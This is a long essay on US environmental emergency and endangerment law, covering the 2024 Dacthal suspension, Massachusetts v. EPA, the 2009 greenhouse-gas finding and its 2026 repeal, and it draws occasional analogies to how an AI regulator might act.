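DCPA, sold as Dacthal, is a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli, kale and onions. By 1999 the EPA had signs that it affected the thyroid gland in rats. Thyroid hormones guide brain development before birth, so in 2013 the agency demanded further studies from AMVAC, the only company with a registration for DCPA. One was a test comparing its effects on pregnant rats with those on their fetuses.

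AMVAC sent a preliminary report in May 2021. In April 2022 the EPA gave notice that it intended to suspend the main registration over the missing data, and the company submitted the full study that August. According to the emergency order (Federal Register, 2024), a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight disturbed the hormones of fetal rats, while the mothers showed no thyroid effects at 10 milligrams. The EPA estimated that some people handling the product were taking in up to 2.42 milligrams, so a pregnant worker could feel well while absorbing more than twice the dose that had affected the fetuses.

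In May 2023 the agency completed an exposure assessment and found risks of concern for workers even with maximum protective equipment, and for bystanders more than 300 feet from a treated field. In April 2024 it publicly warned farm workers, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Bans Pesticide Dacthal in Emergency Order Citing Health Risk* reports. It announced the emergency suspension on 6 August 2024, eleven years after demanding the data, two years after receiving the full study and about fifteen months after the exposure assessment.

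The EPA could find an emergency after so long because FIFRA has the agency compare the danger with the time the remaining procedure would take, not the time already taken. The agency found an "imminent hazard" because continued use during cancellation proceedings would probably do more harm than good. It found an "emergency" because serious harm was substantially likely even during the much shorter suspension hearing.

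The first finding also required the EPA to weigh costs, which it could not do when it set the national standard for lead. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale had few other ways to control weeds before their crops came up, so losing DCPA could cost them a lot, but growers who transplanted broccoli or cabbage had adequate alternatives. In what it called a "rough and ready balancing," the agency concluded that the risks to unborn children outweighed the benefits of DCPA.

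AMVAC had already promised to stop selling DCPA until the EPA approved new labels. The agency decided this was not enough, because it could not enforce the promise and growers still held stocks. The order banned all use and allowed distribution only to return the product to AMVAC.

The EPA (2024) described the suspension as its first emergency action of this type in almost 40 years. The earlier one was apparently the 1986 suspension of some 300 products containing dinoseb, another weedkiller. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, four companies asked for a hearing but withdrew their requests within two weeks. The dinoseb suspension became final on 30 October 1986.

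### Orders before a hearing

The U.S. Constitution forbids the federal government to take a person's or company's property without due process of law. This normally means notice and a chance to respond before the government acts, but the requirement is flexible. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), people must be able to respond at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner. In an emergency, that can be after the order takes effect.

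In its 1999 guidance on section 303, the EPA applied this test cautiously. The agency did not think it always needed to hold an evidentiary hearing before issuing or enforcing an order. But it told staff to let the company comment on the order and discuss how to comply, unless there was reasonable cause to fear the delay would do harm.

Under the guidance, staff can also support an order with medical reports, expert opinion or statements from current and former employees, without preparing a formal risk assessment. When time is short, they can write a brief memorandum and add a fuller statement later. The EPA expected courts to demand less information when the danger was more acute. This partly shows what an official could put in the record for an AI order signed over a weekend. The brief memorandum would still have to contain the real reasons, because judges consider only the reasons the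 agency gave for its decision.

It is less clear when a company can get a judge to review the order. In 1999 the EPA believed that nobody could challenge a section 303 order in court until the agency tried to enforce it, though the text of section 303 contains no such rule. If the EPA was right, a company that thought an order was mistaken could either obey it and bear the cost, or disobey it and risk penalties if a judge later upheld the order. The time limit makes this less harsh, because the order lapses unless the EPA sues within 60 days. Section 7003 has no such limit and allows fines of up to $5,000 for each day of wilful disobedience. The drinking-water clause allows up to $15,000 a day.

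Congress gave pesticide makers more protection. Before an ordinary suspension, the EPA must notify the company, which has five days to ask for a hearing. The hearing must normally start within five days of the request. The presiding officer then has ten days after the evidence closes to make recommendations, and the Administrator has seven more to decide. These deadlines total 27 days, not counting the hearing. An emergency order takes effect before any of these steps, but the company still gets the hearing afterwards. It can also go straight to a district court, which can put the suspension on hold if the order was arbitrary or the EPA did not follow the required procedure.

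### How often and how fast

Adashek found sixteen uses of section 303 between 1971 and 2023, or about one every three years. At least four were lawsuits rather than orders. The list may be incomplete because she included only the cases she could find. Accounts also differ on basic facts. For example, she counts 23 industrial sources in the Birmingham case, while the EPA counts 27 plants. Use did not increase much at first after Congress gave the agency more power. In the eight and a half years after Congress extended orders to 60 days, the EPA used its new authority against a specific source only three times.

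The government used the waste clause, section 7003, far more, and by August 1981 it had filed 59 lawsuits that relied on it. Of the first 51 suits under the waste law and similar clauses, 30 concerned inactive sites. Most of this work was cleaning up old dumps, where the danger had built up over years.

The low number of orders does not show whether the EPA was careful or too slow. Adashek considers its use of section 303 "consistent and strategic". The agency's guidance suggests some concern about underuse, since it reminded staff that Congress wanted them to act before anyone was hurt. A company may also agree to stop when it learns an order is coming, and the count would not include such cases.

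The evidence of a missed emergency is clearer in Flint, Michigan. City, state and federal officials knew by February 2015 that the drinking water was contaminated. The EPA issued an order under section 1431 only after the city declared an emergency in December 2015 and the state declared one in January 2016. By then, many of the city's 100,000 residents had been exposed to harmful levels of lead.

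Once the EPA decides to act, the procedure can be very quick. The Birmingham order followed two days of high readings, and the Dacthal order took effect as soon as an official signed it. The long delays came earlier, while the agency was gathering evidence or deciding what to do. In Birmingham, monitors were already measuring the air, but for Dacthal the EPA waited nine years for the study it needed from the manufacturer.

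## 1999 to 2012: Massachusetts v. EPA and the greenhouse-gas finding

With Dacthal and the Birmingham steel plants, the EPA chose when to decide whether there was a danger. Outsiders can also press an agency to decide by petitioning it to write a rule. The agency may refuse, but it must explain why, and the petitioners can ask a court to review its reasons. On 20 October 1999, 19 private organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and trucks under section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act. They included Greenpeace, two solar-energy trade associations and the Green Party of Rhode Island.

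The petition named four gases: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in air conditioning. The petitioners had some reason for hope because, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Massachusetts et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al* (2007), the EPA's general counsel had concluded in 1998 that the agency had the power to regulate carbon dioxide. His successor repeated that view to a congressional committee two weeks before the petition arrived.

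The EPA took fifteen months to ask for public comments, and then received more than 50,000. Meanwhile the White House asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review the science. The council reported in 2001 that human activities were adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere and causing temperatures to rise, but cautioned that the link between those gases and the climate changes of the twentieth century could not be "unequivocally established".

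On 8 September 2003 the EPA refused the petition, now claiming that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. It relied on a 2000 Supreme Court ruling that the Food and Drug Administration could not use its general power over drugs to regulate tobacco. The EPA reasoned that limits on greenhouse gases would have even greater economic and political effects, so Congress would have granted such a power explicitly. This argument was an early version of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. The EPA invoked the doctrine again in 2025, when it proposed to repeal the greenhouse-gas finding.

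The agency added that it would not regulate even if it could, citing the council's remark about the unproven link. It also preferred the President's programme of research and voluntary cuts to vehicle standards, which it called a "piecemeal approach". It feared that such standards would make it harder for him to persuade developing countries to cut their own emissions.

The petitioners, joined by Massachusetts and other state and local governments, lost two to one in the D.C. Circuit in 2005. The Supreme Court reversed that decision five to four on 2 April 2007.

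### What the Administrator has to judge

Justice Stevens, who had written the benzene opinion 27 years earlier, wrote for the majority. He first considered whether greenhouse gases are "air pollutants". The Act defines the term as "any air pollution agent", including any physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. Carbon dioxide plainly fits the second half of that definition, and the majority found the text unambiguous. Legislators in 1970 had barely discussed global warming, but Stevens thought they had chosen broad words so that new science would not make the Act obsolete.

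He also distinguished the tobacco case. If tobacco had counted as a drug, the Food and Drug Administration would have had to ban it, which Congress clearly did not want. The EPA would only limit emissions, and the Act required it to allow time for new technology and to consider the cost.

The next dispute was over the word "judgment". Section 202(a) requires standards for pollutants that, in the Administrator's judgment, contribute to air pollution which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public. The EPA had read this as letting it decide whether regulation was wise. The majority held that the judgment had to be about whether a pollutant met the statutory test, and that the word was not "a roving license to ignore the statutory text". The EPA could not avoid that question because it thought regulation unwise. Voluntary programmes and foreign negotiations might be sensible concerns,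 but they have no bearing on whether car exhaust contributes to global warming.

The EPA could therefore find endangerment and regulate, find that there was none, or give a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide. Scientific uncertainty would justify not deciding only if it was "so profound that it precludes EPA from making a reasoned judgment", and the agency would have to say so. An official who is 80 per cent sure that a gas is dangerous can make a reasoned judgment, so her remaining doubt does not excuse her from making one. The wording Congress adopted in 1977 requires only a reasonable forecast, so the agency cannot avoid making the finding because it lacks proof.

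The Court sent the petition back to the EPA and told the agency to base its answer on the statute, but it did not order the agency to find endangerment.

### The dissents on standing and delay

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, would have dismissed the case for lack of standing, without deciding these questions. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, or face an imminent one, that the defendant helped to cause and that a court ruling would probably help to remedy.

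Massachusetts relied on its coastline, much of which the state owned, to show that it had been harmed. Its experts estimated that global warming had raised sea levels by 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century, and that the sea had already begun to cover some of the land. American transport produced more than 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, so limits on emissions from new vehicles would reduce the risk at least a little. The majority found that sufficient, partly because it thought a state deserved "special solicitude" when it sued to protect its territory.

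Roberts considered the loss of land "pure conjecture". One expert had predicted a sea-level rise of 20 to 70 centimetres by 2100, but the computer model used to map the threatened land had an average elevation error of 30 centimetres and a maximum error of 70. New vehicles produced less than 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, and about 80 per cent of all emissions came from outside the United States. He also complained that accepting a century-long forecast made the requirement of an imminent injury "utterly toothless". Judges had already interpreted "imminent" broadly in the emergency clauses of environmental laws.

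His figures are a good reason to doubt that American vehicle standards would save any particular beach. But a court that applied his test strictly could almost never hear a case about a danger that many small sources create together. Stevens answered that agencies rarely solve a large problem in one step, and that courts can still check whether a single step is lawful.

Justice Scalia, joined by the same three colleagues, argued that the EPA had been entitled to put off the decision. He agreed that the Administrator's judgment, once made, had to be about endangerment, but he argued that the Act set no deadline for making it. When Congress wants a private request to force an agency to decide, Scalia wrote, it says so, and he cited a statute that gave officials 120 days to act on a complaint. He thought effects on foreign policy and on other government programmes were normal reasons for an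 agency to wait. He would have deferred to the EPA's reading of the Act under a rule that the Court later abandoned in *Loper Bright*.

Scalia also thought the EPA had met the majority's own test, and he quoted a passage of more than a page from the agency's refusal about how much scientists did not know about the climate. Stevens replied for the majority that the agency had concluded only that standards would not be "effective or appropriate" at that time. Stevens was right, because the EPA had listed many uncertainties without claiming that they prevented it from reaching a judgment.

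Scalia's point about timing is harder to answer, because section 202(a) sets no deadline for making the judgment. But his reading would have let the EPA avoid a mandatory duty indefinitely by never addressing the question that triggers it. Congress could prevent this dispute in an AI statute by setting a deadline for the agency to answer a petition and specifying the acceptable reasons for delay.

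Scalia argued that a substance must first be an "air pollution agent" to count as an air pollutant, just as "any American automobile, including any truck or minivan" does not cover a foreign minivan. Otherwise, he wrote, everything airborne, "from Frisbees to flatulence", would be an air pollutant. The broader reading is less absurd than this suggests, because under section 202(a) the EPA cannot regulate an air pollutant from vehicles unless it also finds that the pollutant contributes to a danger, which it is unlikely to find for Frisbees.

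### Two findings and six gases

The EPA published an overview of the science and its legal options in July 2008, and proposed its findings in April 2009. It received more than 380,000 comments, about 370,000 of them from mass-mail campaigns. Its answers to the rest filled most of eleven volumes. Lisa Jackson, the Administrator under President Obama, signed the final findings on 7 December 2009.

The EPA's *Endangerment and Cause or Contribute Findings for Greenhouse Gases* (2009) contains two separate determinations. In the endangerment finding, Jackson determined that the build-up of six greenhouse gases in the atmosphere endangers the health and welfare of current and future generations. The six were the four in the petition, plus perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride. In the cause-or-contribute finding, she determined that emissions from new vehicles and engines add to that build-up.

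Jackson treated the six gases as a single pollutant because sources emit them directly, they last long enough to spread evenly around the world, and they all trap heat. Scientists and governments also usually deal with them together. The grouping meant that the EPA did not have to show that each gas was dangerous by itself. It also meant that the pollutant included two gases that were not among the four key ones the agency attributed to vehicles.

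To measure the contribution, the EPA converted each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. By this measure, the vehicles that section 202(a) covers produced about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions and just over 23 per cent of American emissions. Apart from the United States itself, only China, Russia and India emitted more in total than these vehicles did. The EPA set no minimum share, though it accepted that a truly trivial share might not count.

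Congress would face a similar choice about grouping in an AI law. A regulator could assess each company's model separately, or assess the danger from all models with a certain capability and then ask which companies contribute to it.

### Relying on other people's assessments

The EPA based the finding mainly on reports from the National Research Council, the U.S. Global Change Research Program (which coordinates federal climate research) and the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It did no climate research of its own for the finding. Staff summarised the reports in a technical document and revised it after two rounds of public comment.

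Some commenters wanted the EPA to reassess all the underlying studies. The agency replied that the reports already combined thousands of studies and covered every step from emissions to harm. More experts had reviewed the reports than would review a scientific journal article, and the U.S. government had reviewed and accepted them. The EPA had helped write and review some of the reports. This gave its staff a good understanding of the evidence, but it made the reports a less independent check on the agency's views.

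Using several sources protected the finding against problems in any one of them. One commenter asked the EPA to reopen the comment period because a British research unit had allegedly destroyed its raw temperature data. The agency answered that two American records, from NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, showed essentially the same long-term trend.

### Weighing the risks without a number

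The EPA weighed the likelihood of harm against its severity on a sliding scale, as the D.C. Circuit had done for leaded petrol in *Ethyl*. Even a small likelihood of catastrophic harm could be enough for an endangerment finding, and the EPA did not specify a minimum probability.

Jackson instead considered the risks one by one and then asked whether, taken together, they endangered the public. She gave considerable weight to evidence that warming would worsen smog, because ozone, the main ingredient of smog, was already a serious health problem in many cities. She also found strong evidence of danger from rising seas. The EPA concluded that even a low probability of more destructive hurricanes was enough to show that coastal communities were endangered. It gave less weight to allergies and to diseases spread by insects and other carriers, because the evidence was more uncertain.

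The EPA also considered benefits. Warmer winters would prevent some deaths from cold, though recent evidence suggested that extra deaths from heat would probably outnumber them. Some crops might grow better over the next few decades, and the agency judged these gains roughly comparable to the risks to other parts of farming. After that, it expected the harm to agriculture to grow.

Some commenters argued that the law required at least a "significant risk of harm", a phrase they took from the leaded-petrol case, though it also recalls the benzene decision. The EPA replied that the D.C. Circuit had found a significant risk sufficient in the leaded-petrol case but had not made it a minimum. This is a fair reading, since the judges had expressly declined to decide how far the standard might reach.

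The drawback is that the 2009 document does not show how weak the evidence could have been and still supported the finding. This mattered little for climate change, because the evidence for several of the harms was strong. For an AI danger, two competent experts might give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. An official using the EPA's method could then find endangerment or not, depending on which expert she believed.

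### From a power to a duty

Under Section 202(a), the Administrator "shall" set standards for pollutants that meet the endangerment test. The EPA cannot set such standards until it makes the finding and must set them once it does, although the Supreme Court noted that it keeps considerable freedom over their timing and content.

The EPA left costs out of the finding because Congress had divided the decision into two steps. The agency first decides whether there is a danger and whether vehicles contribute to it. It considers the cost of the standards and the time manufacturers need to develop the technology only when it writes the standards. The agency therefore cannot deny that a danger exists because the remedy would be expensive. Once it has found a danger, high costs can weaken or delay the standards but not prevent them.

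Several commenters argued that the EPA also had to show that vehicle standards would prevent a substantial part of the danger. They doubted that it could, for much the same reasons as Roberts. The agency answered that the statute required no such showing, and that making one would mean predicting the effects of rules it might not write for decades. The agency was probably right about the law, but, as the commenters saw, a finding can oblige an agency to impose costs on an industry even if the resulting rule would do little about the danger.

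The EPA usually proposed an endangerment finding together with the standards that would follow from it. It issued the greenhouse-gas finding separately, and some commenters objected that they could not see what it would lead to. In September 2009, the EPA and the Department of Transportation proposed standards for cars and light trucks from model years 2012 to 2016. The average limit was 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, equivalent to 35.5 miles per gallon if manufacturers met it entirely through better fuel economy. The agencies issued the final standards in spring 2010.

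The petition had taken about ten and a half years to produce standards, far too long for an emergency. The EPA took almost four years to refuse it, and the lawsuit took another three and a half. After losing, the agency needed two years and eight months to make the finding, but only about five more months to complete the standards, which it had been drafting alongside the finding.

The Court's ruling may not have been enough to produce the finding. It required the EPA to give a reasoned answer, but left the agency free to decide that there was no endangerment or to explain why it could not tell. The EPA made no finding in the remaining 21 months of the Bush administration and proposed one three months after President Obama took office, so the answer may have depended on who was President.

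### The 2012 decision

Several states and industry groups sued and also asked the EPA to reconsider the findings. The EPA (2010) declined that August. On 26 June 2012, a three-judge D.C. Circuit panel unanimously upheld the finding and the vehicle standards in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. E.P.A* (2012).

The challengers argued that the evidence was too uncertain. The court answered that some uncertainty was not enough to overturn a finding under a law designed to prevent harm, and that the EPA could not do the job Congress had given it if it had to wait for certainty. The agency had a substantial scientific record, and it based its conclusion that people were causing the warming on the physics of heat-trapping gases, evidence of past climates, and computer models. The challengers also complained that the EPA had never said how much risk was too much. The court, following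 *Ethyl*, held that the agency did not need to set a minimum level of risk.

The challengers also complained that the EPA had delegated its judgment to the IPCC and the other two bodies. The judges quickly dismissed this, noting that scientists routinely build on summaries of earlier work and that the EPA did not have to prove the existence of atoms again whenever it faced a scientific question. Jackson had relied on the outside bodies for evidence about the climate, but she had decided herself whether that evidence met the statutory test.

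That distinction would also help an AI regulator that relied on tests by a company or an outside laboratory. The regulator would be in a weaker position than the EPA if the tests were unpublished, because the climate assessments the EPA relied on had gone through years of open review. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed the EPA's finding under the lenient arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

In December 2012 the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case, with Judges Brown and Kavanaugh dissenting. The part of the programme that eventually failed covered factories and other buildings rather than cars. The EPA believed that once it regulated greenhouse gases from vehicles, the Act automatically required large stationary sources of those gases to get permits. But Congress had set the permit thresholds for ordinary pollutants, and carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger quantities. To avoid an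 unmanageable number of permits, the EPA's rules initially limited the requirement to the biggest emitters.

In June 2014 the Supreme Court rejected much of this approach in an opinion by Scalia. The D.C. Circuit then struck down the parts of the rules that would have covered roughly 6 million small sources, according to *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc., et al. v. EPA*, a case summary by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one of the challengers. The Supreme Court had declined to review the endangerment finding, which remained in force until the EPA rescinded it in February 2026.

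## 2025 and 2026: the repeal of the greenhouse-gas finding

The EPA took ten years to make the greenhouse-gas finding, counting from the 1999 petition, and about thirteen months to repeal it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the agency to report on whether the finding was lawful and still applicable. Lee Zeldin, the new Administrator, signed a proposal to rescind it on 29 July 2025 and finalized the repeal on 12 February 2026. The repeal appeared in the Federal Register on 18 February (91 Fed. Reg. 7686) and took effect on 20 April.

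The EPA's final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), also repealed every greenhouse-gas standard for cars, trucks and their engines, going back to model year 2012. Manufacturers no longer have to measure or report these emissions. The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the savings in vehicle costs at more than $1.3 trillion. The agency left its limits on traditional air pollutants in place.

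### From a scientific case to a legal one

In the 2025 proposal, the EPA challenged the finding on legal and scientific grounds. It mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. As an alternative, it proposed a new finding that the scientific record did not support the 2009 conclusions, partly because the predictions behind them had been too pessimistic.

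For the science, the agency relied on a report by the Climate Working Group, a panel of five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had engaged to write "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change". On 12 August 2025, two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued over the panel under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires outside advisers to meet in public, open their records and represent a fair balance of views.

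According to Harvard EELP, a federal court in Massachusetts held in September that the law applied to the panel, but refused an immediate injunction because the groups had not shown irreparable harm. In December it ordered the Energy Department to release the panel's records, and the department did so the next month. On 30 January 2026, thirteen days before the final rule, the court declared that the panel had violated the law's requirements on meetings, records and balance.

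The court ruled on how the panel had worked and did not assess its science. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine assessed the science in a report they submitted during the comment period. They concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it had since grown stronger.

By February the EPA had dropped the scientific alternative. It wrote that Zeldin still had concerns about the science, but that an agency with no authority over climate change could not use this law to settle the matter. It therefore treated the National Academies' assessment as irrelevant to the rule. It also declined to answer the comments on climate science, although they made up the largest share of the roughly 572,000 it had received. Guillén and Chemnick (2026) wrote in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* that the repeal "didn't attack science". Some supporters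 still celebrated it as a scientific victory, including Spencer (2026) in *Endangerment Finding Rescission Major Win for Science and the Rule of Law*.

Nobody outside the agency can tell whether the court's ruling on the panel caused the change. The EPA had other reasons to prefer a legal argument. It would have had to defend a new scientific finding on a record that included the National Academies' assessment, and a later Administrator could have replaced it. A court ruling that the Act gives the EPA no power to regulate greenhouse gases would last much longer and, as Harvard EELP notes, would prevent future administrations from regulating them under the Act.

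### Local pollution and global pollution

The EPA's central argument is now that "air pollution" in section 202(a) is best read as pollution that threatens people through local or regional exposure, as smog does. Congress wrote the core of the section in 1965. Between then and 2009, the government used it for at least fifteen rules, all on pollutants such as carbon monoxide, soot and the gases that form smog. In 2008 the EPA described the Act as a law "to control regional pollutants that cause direct health effects".

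Greenhouse gases do harm by warming the climate, and breathing carbon dioxide at outdoor levels makes nobody ill. A tonne emitted in Shanghai warms Ohio as much as a tonne emitted in Detroit. The EPA argues that it would be strange for Congress to have settled national climate policy in a section on car exhaust, decades before most legislators had thought about the subject.

The agency also objected to how Administrator Jackson had made the finding. She issued it without setting standards, whereas the agency's earlier rules had done both together. She also judged the danger from the worldwide build-up of gases separately from the vehicles' contribution to it. The EPA now argues that the statute requires a closer link between the vehicles and the danger, one that does not rely on foreign emissions. CEI, a free-market think tank, had made a similar argument in its comments on the proposal,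 calling the separation a "direct conflict with the plain language of the statute".

*Massachusetts v. EPA* is the main obstacle to the repeal. Jonathan Adler, a legal scholar, explained why in an article for *Regulation*, a magazine of the Cato Institute (2026), which he quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?*. Adler once drafted a brief for Cato that made the EPA's "best reading" argument, and he still has sympathy for it. But he points out that the Supreme Court had "little trouble concluding" that section 202 lets the agency regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles if it judges that they contribute to climate change. The Court rarely reverses its own reading of a statute, because Congress can amend the law if the judges got it wrong.

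The EPA answers that the Court held only that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" and that the agency had given improper reasons for refusing the petition. It adds that the justices did not order it to find endangerment and have never reviewed the finding it then made. This is accurate but does not help the agency much, because the Court told it to judge whether greenhouse gases from cars endanger the public, which would have been pointless if section 202 did not cover that kind of danger. The Act's definition of "welfare" also includes effects on climate. A defender of the repeal could say that the drafters meant local climates, but the text contains no such limit.

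The objections to how Jackson made the finding are harder to dismiss because the Supreme Court has never considered them, although the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012. The demand for a closer link also fits poorly with the House committee's wish in 1977 that the EPA look at the cumulative effect of all sources. A future Administrator could easily answer the objection to a separate finding by issuing the finding and the standards in the same rule.

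### Major questions and the end of deference

The EPA also relies on the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it struck down an EPA plan to use power-plant emission limits to shift electricity generation away from fossil fuels, because Congress had not clearly authorised such a change.

The EPA argues that the same reasoning applies to cars. Its recent greenhouse-gas standards cost billions of dollars a year and increasingly pushed manufacturers towards electric vehicles, but Congress mentioned neither electric cars nor the global climate in section 202(a). On this argument, the EPA can repeal the finding without judging how dangerous climate change is. An op-ed from the Daily Caller News Foundation called the repeal "a legal judgment about who decides".

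This is a serious argument about democratic authority, but the Court rejected an earlier version of it in *Massachusetts* because it found the text clear. *West Virginia* was also about one method of cutting emissions. The doctrine is therefore stronger against a standard that carmakers can meet only by selling electric cars than against the finding itself or the first greenhouse-gas standards, which carmakers could meet by improving fuel economy. Adler thinks there are strong legal arguments against pushing the industry into electric cars, and that none of them requires withdrawing the finding.

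The EPA also relies on *Loper Bright*, which ended *Chevron* deference, the 1984 rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The EPA says parts of the 2009 finding depended on that rule. Jackson had treated the Act's silence as permission to issue a finding without also setting standards, and had used the vagueness of "contribute" to accept a smaller share of the pollution than the agency would normally require for a local problem.

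That is a fair criticism of those two choices, to which courts no longer owe deference. It does not affect the Court's 2007 conclusion, because the majority ruled against the EPA rather than deferring to it. As Adler notes, Chief Justice Roberts, who had dissented in *Massachusetts*, wrote in his *Loper Bright* opinion that the decision did not "call into question" earlier rulings on what statutes mean. The D.C. Circuit also owes no deference to the EPA's new reading of "air pollution".

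Much of this dispute comes from applying general words written in 1965 to a problem Congress had barely discussed. The drafters of an AI law could avoid some such disputes by naming the dangers they have in mind.

### The futility calculation

The EPA's last ground is that regulating greenhouse gases from vehicles is futile. The agency used a model to estimate how much less the world would warm and the seas would rise if every car and truck in the United States stopped emitting them. Because real standards apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate their emissions, the EPA also halved the results as a rough guide to what its strictest standards, issued in 2024, might achieve.

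| Scenario | Effect by 2050 | Effect by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All U.S. vehicle emissions end: warming avoided | 0.013 °C | 0.037 °C |
| All U.S. vehicle emissions end: sea-level rise avoided | 0.09 cm | 1.40 cm |
| Half that effect: warming avoided | 0.007 °C | 0.019 °C |
| Half that effect: sea-level rise avoided | 0.005 cm as printed, apparently a slip for 0.045 cm | 0.7 cm |

For comparison, the agency put the variability in measurements of the global average temperature from 2016 to 2025 at 0.14 °C, almost four times the largest temperature effect in the table. It called the effects *de minimis*, or too small for the law to consider. It therefore concluded that Congress could not have designed section 202 for such a problem, and that imposing trillions of dollars in costs for so little benefit would be unreasonable.

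Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, considers this obvious. In Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), he wrote that the avoided warming and sea-level rise were "likely well less than any ability to detect or measure". (He combined the halved temperature figure for 2050 with the sea-level figure for 2100, but either year would suit his argument.)

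The comparison with measurement error is the weakest part of the case. It shows that the effect of American cars can't be detected in the global temperature record, but it doesn't show that the effect is harmless. The benzene plurality thought a reasonable person might well act on the one-in-a-thousand risk from petrol vapour in its example, even though that risk would hardly show up in national death rates either.

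The argument would also excuse almost everyone. If the world's emissions came from 25 equal sources, each would be responsible for 4 per cent, about the share the EPA attributed to American vehicles in 2009. The argument that eliminating one source would make little difference would apply to each of them, so none would have to cut anything. Jackson had this problem in mind when she wrote that contributors "must do their part".

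The comparison of costs and benefits is more persuasive. A limit on benzene protects the workers it covers, while American vehicle standards leave most of the climate danger in place no matter how much they cost. The majority's remark in *Massachusetts* about solving large problems step by step concerned whether the state could sue, not whether an agency may repeal a rule for achieving too little.

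Costs and small benefits are better reasons for loosening the standards than for withdrawing the finding, because the Act requires the agency to consider costs when it sets the standards. In the proposal, the EPA used the standards' futility mainly as a reason to repeal them even if the finding survived. In the final rule, it also treated futility as an independent ground for rescinding the finding. Adler calls the repeal "a costly, symbolic gesture" and notes that the finding never prevented the agency from relaxing its standards.

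Critics also argue that the EPA cannot both avoid the science and rely on a climate model. Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that the repeal still rests on a scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists makes the same objection more bluntly in *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal*. The agency answers that it only assumed the models were valid for the purposes of this rule. This is a common and proper way to argue in law, but the size of the effect is still a factual estimate, and judges can check whether the record supports it.

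That may be difficult, because the Environmental Defense Fund tried to reproduce the calculation and concluded that the EPA had published too little information for anyone to do so. On costs, the agency wrote that it had not relied on its own regulatory impact analysis for any part of the rule, which is hard to reconcile with an argument about trillions of dollars.

### Petitions, motions and no date for the main briefs

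The futility calculation has also caused a dispute about procedure. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can normally consider only objections that somebody raised during the comment period. If raising an objection then was impracticable, the objector can petition the EPA to reopen the matter, and the agency must do so if the objection is "of central relevance to the outcome of the rule".

In April 2026, environmental and health organisations and 24 state attorneys general filed such petitions. They argued that the EPA had done its technical analysis after the comment period closed, so the final rule was not a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. The petition on the website of Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, describes the modelling as new and badly flawed.

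The EPA can answer that it raised futility in the proposal and did its modelling to evaluate figures that commenters had sent in. This is a reasonable defence of using the futility argument, but the public still had no chance to criticise the final numbers. The agency declared that each of its grounds was enough by itself, so it may do better to argue that an error in the futility calculation would not change the result. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*, reported in June that environmental and public health groups were taking the procedural complaint to court.

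The main challenge began on 18 February, the day the government published the rule, when the American Public Health Association and other nonprofit groups petitioned the D.C. Circuit (No. 26-1037). Eighteen young people brought a separate case the same day, based partly on constitutional and religious-freedom claims, and an electric-vehicle trade association followed two days later. On 19 March, 24 states and about a dozen counties and cities filed *Massachusetts v. EPA*, No. 26-1061.

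The court has moved slowly since then. On 22 April it set deadlines of 20 May for procedural motions and 4 June for motions that might dispose of the case (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). It declined to schedule the main briefs until it had ruled on those motions. On 29 July most of the challengers, including some 20 states, asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. They complained that the EPA had replaced its reliance on the Climate Working Group with an analysis "built on previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs" (quoted in Menton 2026).

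According to another post on *Watts Up With That?*, in mid-August the court had still not decided motions or set a schedule for the main briefs. On 5 October 2026 a panel refused the young people's request to suspend the repeal while their case continued, as Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*.

Menton suspects the challengers of stalling until President Trump leaves office in January 2029, when a new administration could reverse the repeal. They do have that incentive, but the repeal remains in force while they wait, so delay also has a drawback for them.

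### Undoing a finding without refuting it

The EPA repealed the 2009 finding without determining that greenhouse gases are safe. It concluded that Congress never gave it the power to make such a finding about them, and under that conclusion the strength of the evidence no longer matters. An agency could likewise decide that a statute did not cover a certain kind of AI system or harm, and withdraw a finding without addressing the test results behind it.

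The EPA's view of its own powers is not final, and no court has yet ruled on its merits. The agency called its grounds for the repeal independent, so the effect of a ruling in its favour would depend on which of them the judges accepted. If they agreed that "air pollution" means local pollution, or that the major questions doctrine applies, only Congress or a later court decision could restore the agency's power. A future Administrator could make the finding again, and issue standards with it, if the judges relied only on the lack of accompanying standards. If they accepted only the futility argument, a future Administrator could try again with better estimates or a cheaper rule. If they rejected every ground, the agency would have to keep the finding or return to the scientific case against it, which it had dropped.

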